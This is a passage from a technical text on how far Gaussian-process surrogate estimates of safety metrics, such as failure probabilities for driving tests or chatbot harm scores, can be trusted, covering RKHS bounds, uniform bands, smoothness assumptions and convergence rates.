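The paper then cuts off any part of the interval outside $[0, 1]$. It also proves a version centred on the posterior mean of $P_F$, with half-width $\frac{2}{\alpha}\int q(x)(1 - q(x))\,p(x)\,dx$, which is never smaller than the half-width above.

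The intervals are wide because Markov's inequality is loose. In the Brownian example with one measurement, the average of $e(x)$ is 0.172. Dividing by 0.05 gives a half-width of 3.4, so the 95% interval covers everything from 0 to 1. A half-width of 0.001 would require an average misclassification probability of 0.00005.

Which method gives the narrower interval depends on where the surrogate is uncertain. Suppose it is certain everywhere except in a strip that holds 1% of the deployment distribution, where failure and success are equally likely. The posterior mean of the failure probability then cannot be wrong by more than 0.005, but Chebyshev's inequality with the Cauchy-Schwarz limit gives a half-width of 0.022, and Markov's inequality gives 0.1. If the surrogate instead assigns every condition a failure probability of 0.001, the half-width is 0.14 with Chebyshev's inequality and 0.02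 with Markov's. Oakley's simulated functions, described in the previous section, avoid both inequalities and usually give a narrower interval, but the simulation introduces approximation errors.

Sorokin and Rao tried their interval on five test functions with one to six inputs and known failure probabilities between 0.0074 and 0.5. The interval contained the true probability each time, and the actual error was usually at least ten times smaller than the interval implied. They caution that the results depend heavily on the choice of kernel, prior mean and parameters.

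### The worst case for a metric of limited roughness

The second kind of guarantee treats the metric as fixed and involves no probability. It needs a measure of how large and rough a function is, and every kernel supplies one. The kernel determines a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of kernel curves, each centred on some condition $c_i$:

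$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x, c_i), \qquad \|f\|_k^2 = \sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\,\alpha_j\,k(c_i, c_j).$$

The other members are limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of $f$ is $\|f\|_k$. A function with large values needs large weights. So does a function that changes quickly over a short distance, because its neighbouring kernel curves must have large weights of opposite sign.

For the Brownian kernel the norm has a simple form. The RKHS consists of functions that start at $f(0) = 0$ and have a square-integrable slope, and

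$$\|f\|_k^2 = \int_0^1 f'(x)^2\,dx.$$

The straight line $f(x) = x$ has norm 1. A path that climbs steadily to 1 at the midpoint and returns to 0 has slopes of 2 and −2, so its norm is 2.

If the tests are free of noise, the error in the expected metric satisfies

$$|\bar f - \bar m| \le \|f\|_k\,\sqrt V.$$

The proof is short. Take the prior mean to be zero (otherwise, replace $f$ with $f - m_0$). An RKHS has an inner product $\langle f, g\rangle$ with the reproducing property, which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give as part of the definition: $f(x) = \langle f, k(\cdot, x)\rangle$. Averaging both sides over the deployment distribution gives $\bar f = \langle f, \mu\rangle$, where $\mu = \int k(\cdot, x)\,p(x)\,dx$. The surrogate's estimate is a weighted sum of the results, $\bar m = \sum_i w_i f(x_i)$, so

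$$\bar f - \bar m = \Big\langle f,\; \mu - \sum_i w_i\,k(\cdot, x_i)\Big\rangle.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\|f\|_k$ times the norm of the second function. Multiplying out the square of that norm gives

$$\iint k(x, x')\,p(x)\,p(x')\,dx\,dx' - 2\,\mathbf w^\top \mathbf z + \mathbf w^\top K\,\mathbf w.$$

With the Bayesian quadrature weights $\mathbf w = K^{-1}\mathbf z$, the last two terms combine to $-\mathbf z^\top K^{-1}\mathbf z$, so the expression equals $V$.

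$\sqrt V$ is therefore both a typical error for metrics drawn from the prior (the Bayesian reading) and the largest possible error for metrics with an RKHS norm of at most 1 (the worst-case reading). In the Brownian example, metrics drawn from the prior do not satisfy the worst-case assumption, because a Brownian path has no slope anywhere and so lies outside the RKHS.

The readings also depend differently on the kernel's scale. Doubling $\sigma_0$ doubles the width of the credible interval but leaves the worst-case bound unchanged, because $\sqrt V$ doubles while the norm of any given function halves. With noisy tests, the bound covers only part of the error. If the noise is Gaussian with the assumed variance, the error has a fixed part of at most $\|f\|_k\sqrt{V - \nu^2\,\mathbf w^\top\mathbf w}$ and a random part with standard deviation $\nu\sqrt{\mathbf w^\top\mathbf w}$.

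### Bounds from a band around the whole metric

A uniform band requires $|f(x) - m(x)| \le b\,s(x)$ to hold simultaneously at every condition $x$, with a single number $b$. Separate 95% intervals at each condition do not together guarantee such a band. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with ten independent points, each safe with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten are safe is $0.85^{10}$, or about 0.2.

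Once a band holds, limits on the moments follow directly. The error in the mean is at most the average width of the band:

$$|\bar f - \bar m| \le \int |f(x) - m(x)|\,p(x)\,dx \le b\int s(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

Standard deviations obey a triangle inequality: those of $f$ and $m$ over the deployment distribution differ by at most the standard deviation of $f - m$. This is in turn at most the root mean square of $f - m$, so

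$$\big|\mathrm{SD}_p(f) - \mathrm{SD}_p(m)\big| \le b\,\sqrt{\int s(x)^2\,p(x)\,dx}.$$

For the distribution function, note that $f(x)$ can be at or below $t$ only if the lower edge of the band is, and must be if the upper edge is. Therefore

$$P\big(m(X) + b\,s(X) \le t\big) \;\le\; F_Y(t) \;\le\; P\big(m(X) - b\,s(X) \le t\big).$$

When $t$ is the failure threshold, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the failure probability. The bounds hold simultaneously for every level $t$ and every deployment distribution over the conditions the band covers.

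For noise-free tests, the band holds when $b$ is any upper bound on $\|f\|_k$, because the proof above, applied to a single condition instead of the average, gives $|f(x) - m(x)| \le \|f\|_k\,s(x)$.

For noisy tests, $b$ needs a second term. Fiedler and colleagues trace its history. Srinivas and co-workers introduced the first bound of this kind in 2010, for bounded noise. In 2017, Chowdhury and Gopalan extended it to a wider class of noise that includes the Gaussian, with

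$$b = \|f\|_k + R\,\sqrt{2\,\big(\gamma_{n-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $R$ limits the size of the noise, $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the band fails, and $\gamma_{n-1}$ is the most information that $n - 1$ tests could provide about the metric. This last quantity can be hard to compute. A 2021 paper by Fiedler and other co-authors replaced it with one that depends on the tests actually run. For Gaussian noise whose variance $\nu^2$ is below 1 and equals the value used in the surrogate, the formula is

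$$b = \|f\|_k + \sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I + K/\nu^2\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The probability comes from the noise, and $f$ is fixed. The band holds after any number of tests, even if the analyst chooses each test based on earlier results.

If the ten measurements in the Brownian example have added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term of $b$ is 5.5. For a metric with norm 1, $b$ is then 6.5, compared with 1.96 for a 95% interval at a single condition.

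A band also gives wider limits on the mean than a credible interval does, because it allows the surrogate to be too low everywhere at once, so errors in different gaps never cancel. In the noise-free Brownian example, the average of $s(x)$ is $\pi/(8\sqrt n)$, or $0.393/\sqrt n$. At $n = 10$ this is 0.124, while the standard deviation of the mean is 0.029. The ratio of the two grows with $\sqrt n$ and reaches 14 at $n = 100$. If the analyst has a norm bound $B$ and noise-free tests, the worst-case inequality of the last section gives a tighter limit on the error in the mean than the band does, $0.029B$ instead of $0.124B$ at $n = 10$. The band is still useful for the distribution function, which the worst-case inequality does not cover.

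A band can also rest on the prior instead of a norm bound. The Borell-TIS inequality limits how far the maximum of a Gaussian process is likely to rise. Cardelli and colleagues apply it to a Gaussian process posterior over a whole region of inputs. Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, use a sharper form. Let $M$ be the maximum over all conditions of a Gaussian process with mean zero, $M_{1/2}$ its median, and $\sigma_{\max}$ the largest standard deviation at any condition. Then, for any $u \ge 0$,

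$$P\big(M > M_{1/2} + u\big) \le 1 - \Phi(u/\sigma_{\max}).$$

An analyst can estimate the median from a modest number of simulated functions, then use the inequality to bound the rare extremes, which would take many more simulations to observe.

In the noise-free Brownian example with ten measurements, applying this to $f - m$ gives a 95% band that extends 0.68 either side of the posterior mean at all conditions. An exact calculation gives 0.55. Both values are about ten times the corresponding 0.057 for the credible interval for the mean, although all three use the same prior. The band has constant width because, close to a noise-free measurement, a Brownian path strays from the posterior mean by more than any fixed multiple of $s(x)$, so no finite $b$ would work.

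### A failure hidden between the tests

Now suppose the metric is a harm score, on which high values are bad, and all ten measurements return zero. The surrogate, still with the Brownian kernel, estimates the expected score as zero with a standard deviation of 0.029. But the true score rises linearly to 10 midway between two adjacent measurements, then falls linearly back to zero at the second.

The gap is 0.1 wide, so the true mean, which is the area under the tent, is $\tfrac12 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.5$. This is about 17 reported standard deviations from the estimate. If a score above 5 counts as a failure, 5% of conditions fail. But that threshold is everywhere at least 31 of the surrogate's standard deviations above its prediction, so both ends of Sorokin and Rao's 95% interval for the failure probability are zero to hundreds of decimal places.

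Fitting the kernel to the data makes matters worse. For noise-free results, the maximum likelihood estimate of the kernel's scale is

$$\hat\sigma_0^2 = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbf y^\top K^{-1}\mathbf y,$$

with $K$ computed at scale 1. If every result is zero, so is the estimate, and the surrogate reports no uncertainty at all.

The worst-case bound does hold. The tent has slopes of 200 and −200, so its squared norm is $200^2 \times 0.1 = 4{,}000$ and its norm is 63.2. Multiplying by $\sqrt V$ gives a limit of 1.83 on the error in the mean, and the actual error is 0.5. The band with $b = 63.2$ also holds, and it touches the peak of the tent. But the developer cannot learn 63.2 from the data. The data determine only the norm of the posterior mean, which is never larger than the metric's norm and is zero here.

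The Bayesian calculation is correct given its Brownian prior, which practically rules out such a tent. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many functions an analyst should draw from the prior so that at least one is probably close to a given function with norm $B$. The number grows in proportion to $e^{B^2/2}$, which is $e^{2000}$ for the tent.

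Ten conditions drawn at random would have had a 65% chance of including at least one inside the tent. The developer gave up that chance to use equally spaced tests, whose greater efficiency depends on the prior.

### Can anyone know the norm?

Fiedler and colleagues examine how engineers use such bounds in practice with SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying, one after another, only settings that its band marks as safe. The theory requires computing $b$ from an upper bound on the norm. According to the paper, the existing implementations instead set $b$ to a convenient constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, and lose the theoretical guarantee.

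The paper tested the band with $b = 2$ on 100 random functions with norm 10. For each function, 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 measurements were simulated, and a Gaussian process with the correct kernel was fitted to each set. On average, the true function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the band was reliable for some functions but failed most of the time for others. SafeOpt was also run 10,000 times on one function, again with $b = 2$, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

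These failure rates matter more for SafeOpt than for estimating an average, because a function that leaves the band in only one small region counts as a violation but hardly changes the mean.

The computable formulas for $b$ still contain $\|f\|_k$, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can hardly ever derive a bound on this norm from what they know about a system. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a bound. This objection applies fully to moment estimates, because the worst-case bound and any band built on it also depend on a bound on the norm. In the tent example, a wrong norm ruins the result for the mean as well.

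Fiedler and colleagues propose relying instead on a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the metric never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Engineers can interpret $L$ directly as a maximum rate of change. For the tent, $L$ is 200. If all ten measurements are zero, the metric at any point is at most 200 times the distance to the nearest measurement, which limits the error in the mean to 5.

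The table compares the limits on the error in the mean for the ten noise-free measurements. The actual error is 0.5.

| Assumption | General limit | Limit with the tent's true constants |
|---|---|---|
| Metric drawn from the Brownian prior | 0.057, with 95% probability | 0.057 (wrong) |
| Norm at most $B$, worst-case inequality | $0.029B$ | 1.83 |
| Norm at most $B$, through the band | $0.124B$ | 7.85 |
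| Slope at most $L$, all results zero | $0.025L$ | 5 |

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that engineers don't know the Lipschitz constant either, and that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues rule out estimating it in their setting because the necessary experiments would already have to be safe. A developer who tests in a simulator doesn't have that problem, since a simulated crash harms nobody. But ten results of zero give the developer as little information about the Lipschitz constant as about the norm.

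Tokmak and colleagues agree that assuming a known norm is "highly unrealistic", and they try to estimate it from the data, as the earlier method *PACSBO* did in 2024. The 2025 method generates 1,000 random functions that match the test results to within the noise. Each is a sum of about 500 kernel curves with random centres and weights, so its norm is easy to calculate. The algorithm sorts the norms, may discard roughly the 80 largest, and takes the largest remaining norm as its bound. A neural network also sets a minimum for the bound, which makes the bound more cautious, but the guarantee does not depend on it. With the paper's settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that the bound has at least a 90% probability of equalling or exceeding the true norm.

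In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the bound was too low twice. However, the test functions were built much like the random functions inside the algorithm, as sums of kernel curves with random centres.

The theorem also assumes that the norm of the true metric and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the metric, but argue that assuming a tight norm bound also restricts the possible metrics, and that their approach at least adjusts the bound to the data.

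The tent shows how badly this assumption can fail. The paper draws the random weights between −1 and 1. With the Brownian kernel and ten zero results, functions generated this way would have a norm of about 1.6 on average and hardly ever above 3, while the true norm is 63. To produce norms near 63, the analyst would have to draw the weights between about −38 and 38, and the data give no reason to do so. The method no longer requires a guess at the norm itself, but it still requires one at the distribution of norms.

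Tokmak and colleagues estimate separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, because they expect the metric to be roughest in unsafe regions, which their algorithm never enters. This improvement does not carry over to estimating failure probabilities, because that requires knowing how the metric behaves in the unsafe regions.

Others still assume a known bound. Vignola and colleagues assume one for each component of a robot's dynamics, and argue that no control policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge. Their bound measures how far the real dynamics may depart from an initial model, which might come from a simulator or earlier data. This gives engineers something concrete to judge, but they still have to supply the bound's value.

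The worst-case inequality can also help when the norm is unknown. For noise-free tests and a zero prior mean, it implies that any metric whose average differs from the estimate by $d$ must have a norm of at least $d/\sqrt V$. In the example with ten zero results, an error of 0.5 requires a norm of at least 17.3. Of the metrics consistent with the results that have this error, the one with the smallest norm has a hump 0.75 high in each of the ten gaps. The tent has a larger norm. The developer can then ask whether anything in the system could produce such humps between the tested conditions.

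## How smooth the safety metric has to be

Whether a metric could hide a tall hump between two tests depends on how smooth it is, and the kernel settles this before any test. Mathematicians measure smoothness by counting derivatives. A function has smoothness order $s$ if its derivatives up to order $s$ are square-integrable. The Fourier transform $\hat f(\xi)$, which gives the strength of the oscillation in $f$ at frequency $\xi$, extends the definition to fractional orders:

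$$\int \big(1 + \|\xi\|^2\big)^{s}\,|\hat f(\xi)|^2\,d\xi < \infty.$$

The higher the order, the faster the rapid oscillations must die out. (The order $s$ is a single number, unrelated to the posterior standard deviation $s(x)$.) Three features that occur in safety metrics limit the order:

| Feature | Example | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | A controller switches to a different braking mode | just under 1/2 |
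| Square-root onset | Impact speed, just above the highest speed from which the car can stop | just under 1 |
| Kink | Smallest distance, where the nearest road user changes from a cyclist to a pedestrian | just under 3/2 |

The second feature is steep. If a car braking at a constant rate can just stop in time from 45 km/h, then from 46 km/h it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{46^2 - 45^2} \approx 9.5$ km/h. With several conditions, a jump or kink lies along a surface in the space of conditions, and its order is the same as with one condition.

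### What each kernel assumes

The Matérn kernels let the analyst choose the smoothness through a parameter $\nu$. Stuart and Teckentrup (2016), in *Posterior Consistency for Gaussian Process Approximations of Bayesian Posterior Distributions*, give the general form, with $\rho = \|x - x'\|$:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_0^2\,\frac{2^{1-\nu}}{\Gamma(\nu)}\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,\rho}{\ell}\right)^{\!\nu} B_\nu\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,\rho}{\ell}\right),$$

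where $\Gamma$ is the Gamma function and $B_\nu$ a modified Bessel function. For $\nu = 1/2$ it reduces to $\sigma_0^2 e^{-\rho/\ell}$, and for $\nu = 3/2$ to $\sigma_0^2\big(1 + \sqrt3\rho/\ell\big)e^{-\sqrt3\rho/\ell}$.

With $d$ conditions, the RKHS of this kernel consists of the functions of order $\nu + d/2$. Functions drawn from the prior are rougher, with an order just under $\nu$.

| Kernel | Typical draw | Order of draws | Order of the RKHS, $d = 1$ | Order of the RKHS, $d = 10$ |
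|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, $\nu = 1/2$ | Continuous, no derivative | just under 1/2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 3/2$ | One derivative | just under 3/2 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 5/2$ | Two derivatives | just under 5/2 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Squared exponential | Infinitely many derivatives | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The Brownian kernel belongs with the first row, since its RKHS has order 1 and its draws have order just under 1/2.

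The squared exponential kernel is the limit as $\nu \to \infty$, and using it means assuming much more than smoothness. As Stuart and Teckentrup note, its RKHS contains only analytic functions. The values of an analytic function on any small interval determine it everywhere. A harm score that is exactly zero under all ordinary conditions and positive under extreme ones is therefore outside this RKHS, however gently it rises. In effect, using this kernel means assuming that someone with perfect knowledge of ordinary driving could work out how the car behaves in an emergency.

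### Why draws from the prior lie outside the RKHS

Suppose the metric is a draw from the prior, the prior mean is zero, and the tests are noise-free. Then $\mathbf y^\top K^{-1}\mathbf y$ has a chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, so its expected value is $n$. It also equals the squared RKHS norm of the posterior mean, which is a lower bound on the metric's squared RKHS norm. This bound grows without limit as the developer adds tests, so the metric's RKHS norm is infinite.

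The Brownian paths in the previous section are therefore typical. For every kernel in the table, the credible interval and the worst-case bound rest on assumptions that cannot both hold. For a Matérn kernel with $d$ deployment conditions, these assumptions differ by $d/2$ orders of smoothness, which is half an order for one condition and five orders for ten.

The right kernel for a metric of known order also depends on the noise. *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* (Wynne, Briol and Girolami, 2020) proves error bounds with and without Gaussian noise. Without noise, the bound is best when the kernel's RKHS has the same order as the metric. With noise, it is best when draws from the Gaussian process have the same order as the metric, which requires an RKHS $d/2$ orders smoother than the metric.

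### Convergence rates and the number of conditions

Smoothness pays off in the rate at which the error falls. The fill distance $h$ of a set of tests is the greatest distance from any possible condition to its nearest test. Kanagawa, Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Deterministic Kernel-Based Quadrature Rules in Misspecified Settings*, prove that for noise-free tests, a metric in an RKHS of order $s$ and a bounded deployment density,

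$$|\bar f - \bar m| \le C\,\|f\|_k\,h^{s},$$

provided that $s$, rounded down to a whole number, exceeds $d/2$. The constant $C$ does not depend on the tests. On a regular grid the spacing shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, so the error in the expected metric falls at least as fast as $n^{-s/d}$. No rule with fixed test points can guarantee a better rate for all such metrics. Because $s/d$ exceeds 1/2, the rate always beats the $n^{-1/2}$ of random sampling.

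For a metric of order 2 with two conditions, $d/2$ is 1, so the theorem applies and the error falls as $n^{-1}$. With ten conditions, $d/2$ is 5, and the theorem no longer applies. Functions of order 2 in ten dimensions do not even form an RKHS, because a bound on their norm does not bound their value at a single point. A spike of height 1 and width $w$ has a squared norm roughly proportional to $w^{d - 2s}$, here $w^6$, so a narrow enough spike has a norm close to zero wherever it is located.

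A second theorem by Kanagawa and colleagues, on kernels that are too smooth, covers some of these metrics. It requires the metric to have bounded, uniformly continuous derivatives up to a whole-number order $s$, and the tests to be neither too far apart nor too close together. For $d = 10$ and $s = 2$, it gives a rate of $n^{-0.2}$, which is much worse than the rate for random sampling.

| Method | Rate | Increase in tests for one tenth of the error |
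|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, any number of conditions | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |
| Surrogate, order 2, one condition | $n^{-2}$ | 3.2 times |
| Surrogate, order 2, two conditions | $n^{-1}$ | 10 times |
| Surrogate, order 2, ten conditions | $n^{-0.2}$ | 100,000 times |

These guarantees are for the least favourable metric. A metric defined over ten conditions that depends mainly on two may behave much more like the two-dimensional case, if the fitted length scales reflect this.

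The guarantees also require very closely spaced tests. The first theorem applies only when $h$ is below a constant for which Kanagawa and colleagues give a formula. For two conditions on a unit square and a kernel of order 2, the constant is about 0.0011, and a square grid that fine has about 400,000 tests. A developer who could run that many would not need a surrogate. The constant comes from the method of proof, and the paper's one-dimensional simulations follow the predicted rates closely. But for the few dozen tests a developer can typically run, the theorem shows which assumptions matter without giving a usable numerical guarantee.

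### When the kernel is too smooth

An analyst who does not know the metric's true order $s$ may choose a kernel whose order $r$ is too high. Under the second theorem, the error still falls as $n^{-s/d}$, the rate for the true order, if the design is quasi-uniform. A design is quasi-uniform if its fill distance is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest distance between two tests. Wynne and colleagues prove the same rate for a wider range of kernels and deployment densities, and allow the kernel parameters to change as results come in. Their theorem requires $s > d/2$.

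Regular grids are quasi-uniform. Random points fill the space at nearly the best rate, but some fall very close together, so they are not quasi-uniform. Wynne and colleagues add that Latin hypercubes, a popular design that spreads tests evenly along each input separately, are not necessarily quasi-uniform either.

Kanagawa and colleagues tested how much the spacing of points matters on the interval from 0 to 1. They computed Bayesian quadrature weights with kernels of order 1, 2, 3 and 4, then calculated the worst-case error over functions of order 1. With evenly spaced points, the error fell at about $n^{-1.05}$ for all four kernels. They then moved every second point to within $1/(n-1)^2$ of its neighbour. The error now fell at $n^{-1.04}$, $n^{-0.95}$, $n^{-0.92}$ and $n^{-0.75}$ for orders 1 to 4 respectively, so clustering slowed convergence more for smoother kernels.

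Two tests very close together effectively measure the slope of the safety metric. A smooth kernel extends that slope into the gaps on either side, which requires large weights of opposite sign on the two tests. If the metric is rough, that slope is a poor guide to the metric's values further away, and the large weights magnify the error.

This matters for methods that choose each test from earlier results, because they tend to cluster tests near the failure boundary. For methods that search for a maximum, Wynne and colleagues describe a safeguard that allows the next test only where $s(x)$ is at least a set fraction of its largest value. This keeps the design quasi-uniform for sufficiently smooth stationary kernels, but it places some tests in less interesting regions.

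The reported uncertainty is less robust. With fixed kernel parameters, $\sqrt V$ depends only on the kernel and the tests, so on a regular grid it falls as $n^{-r/d}$ for any metric. If the error falls more slowly, as $n^{-s/d}$, the number of reported standard deviations between the estimate and the truth grows as $n^{(r-s)/d}$.

### A step function

A pass/fail metric with one condition shows the effect exactly. Let $f$ be 0 below an unknown point $c$ between 0 and 1, and 1 at $c$ and above. As in the earlier Brownian example, $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the developer measures $f$ without noise at $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$.

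With the Brownian kernel, the surrogate joins the results with straight lines. It is wrong only in the gap that contains the step, where it counts half of the gap as failing, so the error is at most $1/(2n)$. The reported standard deviation is $1/(\sqrt{12}\,n)$, and 1.96 times this is $0.566/n$, so the 95% interval contains the true mean wherever the step lies. A unit step at a uniformly random position satisfies $\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')] = \min(x, x')$, the same as Brownian motion, so $V$ is exactly the estimate's mean squared error over such steps.

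Now take a kernel one order smoother, the covariance of the *integral* of a Brownian path:

$$k(x, x') = \int_0^1 \max(x-u,\,0)\,\max(x'-u,\,0)\,du.$$

The posterior mean is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that overshoots on both sides of the step, below 0 and above 1. The overshoots cancel in the average, so the estimate of the mean is practically the same as before unless the step is very near the right-hand end. But the reported standard deviation is now close to $1/(\sqrt{720}\,n^2)$.

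| Tests $n$ | Typical largest error | Reported SD, Brownian kernel | Reported SD, smoother kernel | Share of step positions inside the smoother kernel's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.00040 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0029 | 0.0000038 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00029 | 0.000000037 | 0.015% |

With ten tests, the true mean can already lie 125 reported standard deviations from the estimate, and more tests make the coverage worse.

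The smoothness order can also overstate the estimate's error, as it does for the step. The step's order is just under 1/2, which fails the condition $s > d/2$, yet the error falls as $1/n$ because a single jump affects only one gap between tests. This advantage shrinks with more conditions because, on a regular grid, the surface where the metric jumps crosses a share of the cells roughly proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. With two conditions and 10,000 tests, that is about one cell in a hundred. With ten conditions, 1,024 tests provide only two levels per condition, and the surface may cross most of the cells.

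### How far fitting the scale helps

The example kept the kernel's scale fixed, whereas analysts usually fit it. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, studied noise-free tests with a Matérn or similar kernel whose scale $\sigma_0$ the analyst fits by maximum likelihood. For evenly spread tests and a metric that has order $s$ in a fairly exact sense, with $s \le r$, the fitted scale behaves like

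$$\hat\sigma_0 \sim n^{(r-s)/d\,-\,1/2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. If the metric is rougher than the draws, the exponent is positive and the reported uncertainty widens. If it is smoother than the draws, the uncertainty narrows. The paper concludes that the reported standard deviation can shrink at most $\sqrt n$ times faster than the true error, however wrong the assumed smoothness is. With a fixed scale, the discrepancy can grow much faster.

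Fitting the scale helps a great deal in the step example, because the reported standard deviation then falls at the same rate as the error. Under the smoother kernel, $\mathbf y^\top K^{-1}\mathbf y$ is about $4.39\,n^3$, so $\hat\sigma_0 \approx 2.1n$, which agrees with the formula for $r = 2$ and $s = 1/2$. The reported standard deviation becomes $0.078/n$, which is still too small by a constant factor, since the typical error over random step positions is $0.289/n$. The nominal 95% interval contains the true mean for about 31% of positions, and running more tests does not raise this percentage.

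Cross-validation is the main alternative to maximum likelihood. *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for the Brownian kernel with one condition and no noise. It measures smoothness by how many continuous derivatives a function has, allowing fractions, with a kink counting as 1 and a jump as 0. Maximum likelihood can give well-calibrated intervals for functions with smoothness up to 1, and leave-one-out cross-validation up to 3/2. Cross-validation therefore improves on maximum likelihood only for metrics that are smoother than the prior assumes, where maximum likelihood gives intervals that are too wide. It is no better for rough metrics, and neither range includes jumps.

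For example, when the metric is $x^2$ and we take 100 measurements, the surrogate's error in the mean is 0.000017. Fitting the scale by maximum likelihood gives a reported standard deviation of 0.00033, about 20 times the error, while fitting it by cross-validation gives 0.000058.

Naslidnyk and colleagues also propose *interior* cross-validation, which handles still smoother functions. However, their results are about intervals for the metric at single conditions, and the mean can behave differently. In the $x^2$ example, almost all of the cross-validated scale comes from the measurement at $x = 1$, which has a neighbour on only one side. Leaving that measurement out of the average gives a scale that fits the errors at individual conditions inside the range, but the reported standard deviation of the mean drops to 0.000004, a quarter of the actual error. The surrogate is slightly too high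 in every gap, so the errors add up, but $V$ is calculated as if they largely cancel.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their analysis does not cover fitting other parameters together with the scale, but analysts nearly always fit the length scales too.

### How smooth real metrics are

Deterministic pass/fail outcomes are step functions, so the theorems above do not cover them, whatever the number of dimensions. The theorems also do not cover any metric that jumps when a controller changes mode.

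*Distances and other margins* are usually continuous but have kinks, for instance where a different road user becomes the nearest one. A function with a kink has smoothness of order just under 3/2, which exceeds $d/2$ for one or two conditions but not for the three in the driving example (speed, visibility and sensor noise). Even a well-behaved smallest distance can therefore fall outside the theorem of Wynne and colleagues. It also fails the condition on continuous derivatives in the second theorem of Kanagawa and colleagues. The estimates may well still converge, but the developer cannot cite these theorems as proof.

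*Contact events* make the impact speed rise from zero as a square root at the onset of collision. The impact speed can also jump, when a small change in conditions determines whether a car clips another vehicle at full speed or misses it.

*Random outcomes* are more favourable because $f(x)$ is then the average over repeated runs, and only this average has to be smooth. Suppose a car fails whenever its speed plus a Gaussian sensor error with standard deviation $\tau$ exceeds a limit $c$. Each run either passes or fails, but the failure probability at speed $x$ is $\Phi\big((x - c)/\tau\big)$, which has infinitely many derivatives. This smoothness only helps if the tests are close enough together to capture the transition. If $\tau$ is 1 km/h and the tests are 10 km/h apart, the surrogate is in practice fitting a step.

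Noise in the test results also slows convergence. For noisy tests, a metric of order $s$ and a kernel $d/2$ orders smoother, Wynne and colleagues prove that the expected error in the mean falls at least as fast as $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. For $s = 2$ and $d = 2$ this is $n^{-1/3}$, slower than the $n^{-1/2}$ of random sampling. The bound is probably loose, because the proof bounds the error of the whole function and ignores how errors cancel in the average. But with noise of constant variance, no method can converge faster than $n^{-1/2}$ in general.

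What a surrogate can still do is remove the part of the variance that comes from differences between conditions. For pass/fail outcomes with failure probability $q(x)$ at condition $x$,

$$P_F(1 - P_F) = \mathrm{Var}\big(q(X)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[q(X)\,(1 - q(X))\big].$$

A surrogate can reduce the variance that comes from differences in failure probability between conditions, but not the variance that comes from the randomness of individual runs. If failures are near certain in a small region and almost impossible elsewhere, most of the variance is between conditions, and a surrogate can save many tests. If every condition has the same failure probability of 0.001, none of the variance is between conditions, and a surrogate saves no tests.

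*Text inputs* have no natural distance. To model a chatbot's harm score as a function of the prompt, analysts usually convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a language model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harm score is then assumed to vary smoothly with the embedding. This assumption fails where a small change in the numbers accompanies a large change in the chatbot's answer, as may happen when a user adds the word "not" or rewords a refused request. For an embedding with 768 numbers, the condition $s > d/2$ would require more than 384 derivatives. Real prompts may occupy a region with far fewer effective dimensions, but whether the harm score is smooth there has to be tested empirically.

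### Remedies for discontinuous metrics

The most effective remedy is often to model a continuous margin and apply the threshold afterwards, using the formula for the distribution function given earlier. Suppose a controller fails when its margin falls below zero, and the developer runs tests 0.1 apart. Pass/fail results show only that the boundary lies between two neighbouring tests, so the midpoint can be wrong by up to 0.05. If the margin has a slope of at least 1 and a second derivative of at most 2, a straight line between the margins measured at those two tests locates the boundary to within $2 \times 0.1^2/8 = 0.0025$.

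This remedy requires a margin that is defined under all conditions and has no jumps. Some margins are undefined under some conditions and need a more elaborate model. For example, time to collision has no value when the cars never approach each other.

If tests record only pass or fail, the analyst can use Gaussian process classification. The Gaussian process describes a hidden function $g$, and the failure probability at $x$ is $\Phi(g(x))$, which lies between 0 and 1. The analyst has to approximate the posterior and, as with other transformed metrics, can no longer use the formulas for $\bar m$ and $V$. Each test also gives less information than a measured margin would. When outcomes are deterministic, the method represents the jump between pass and fail as a steep but smooth slope, so it still assumes smoothness.

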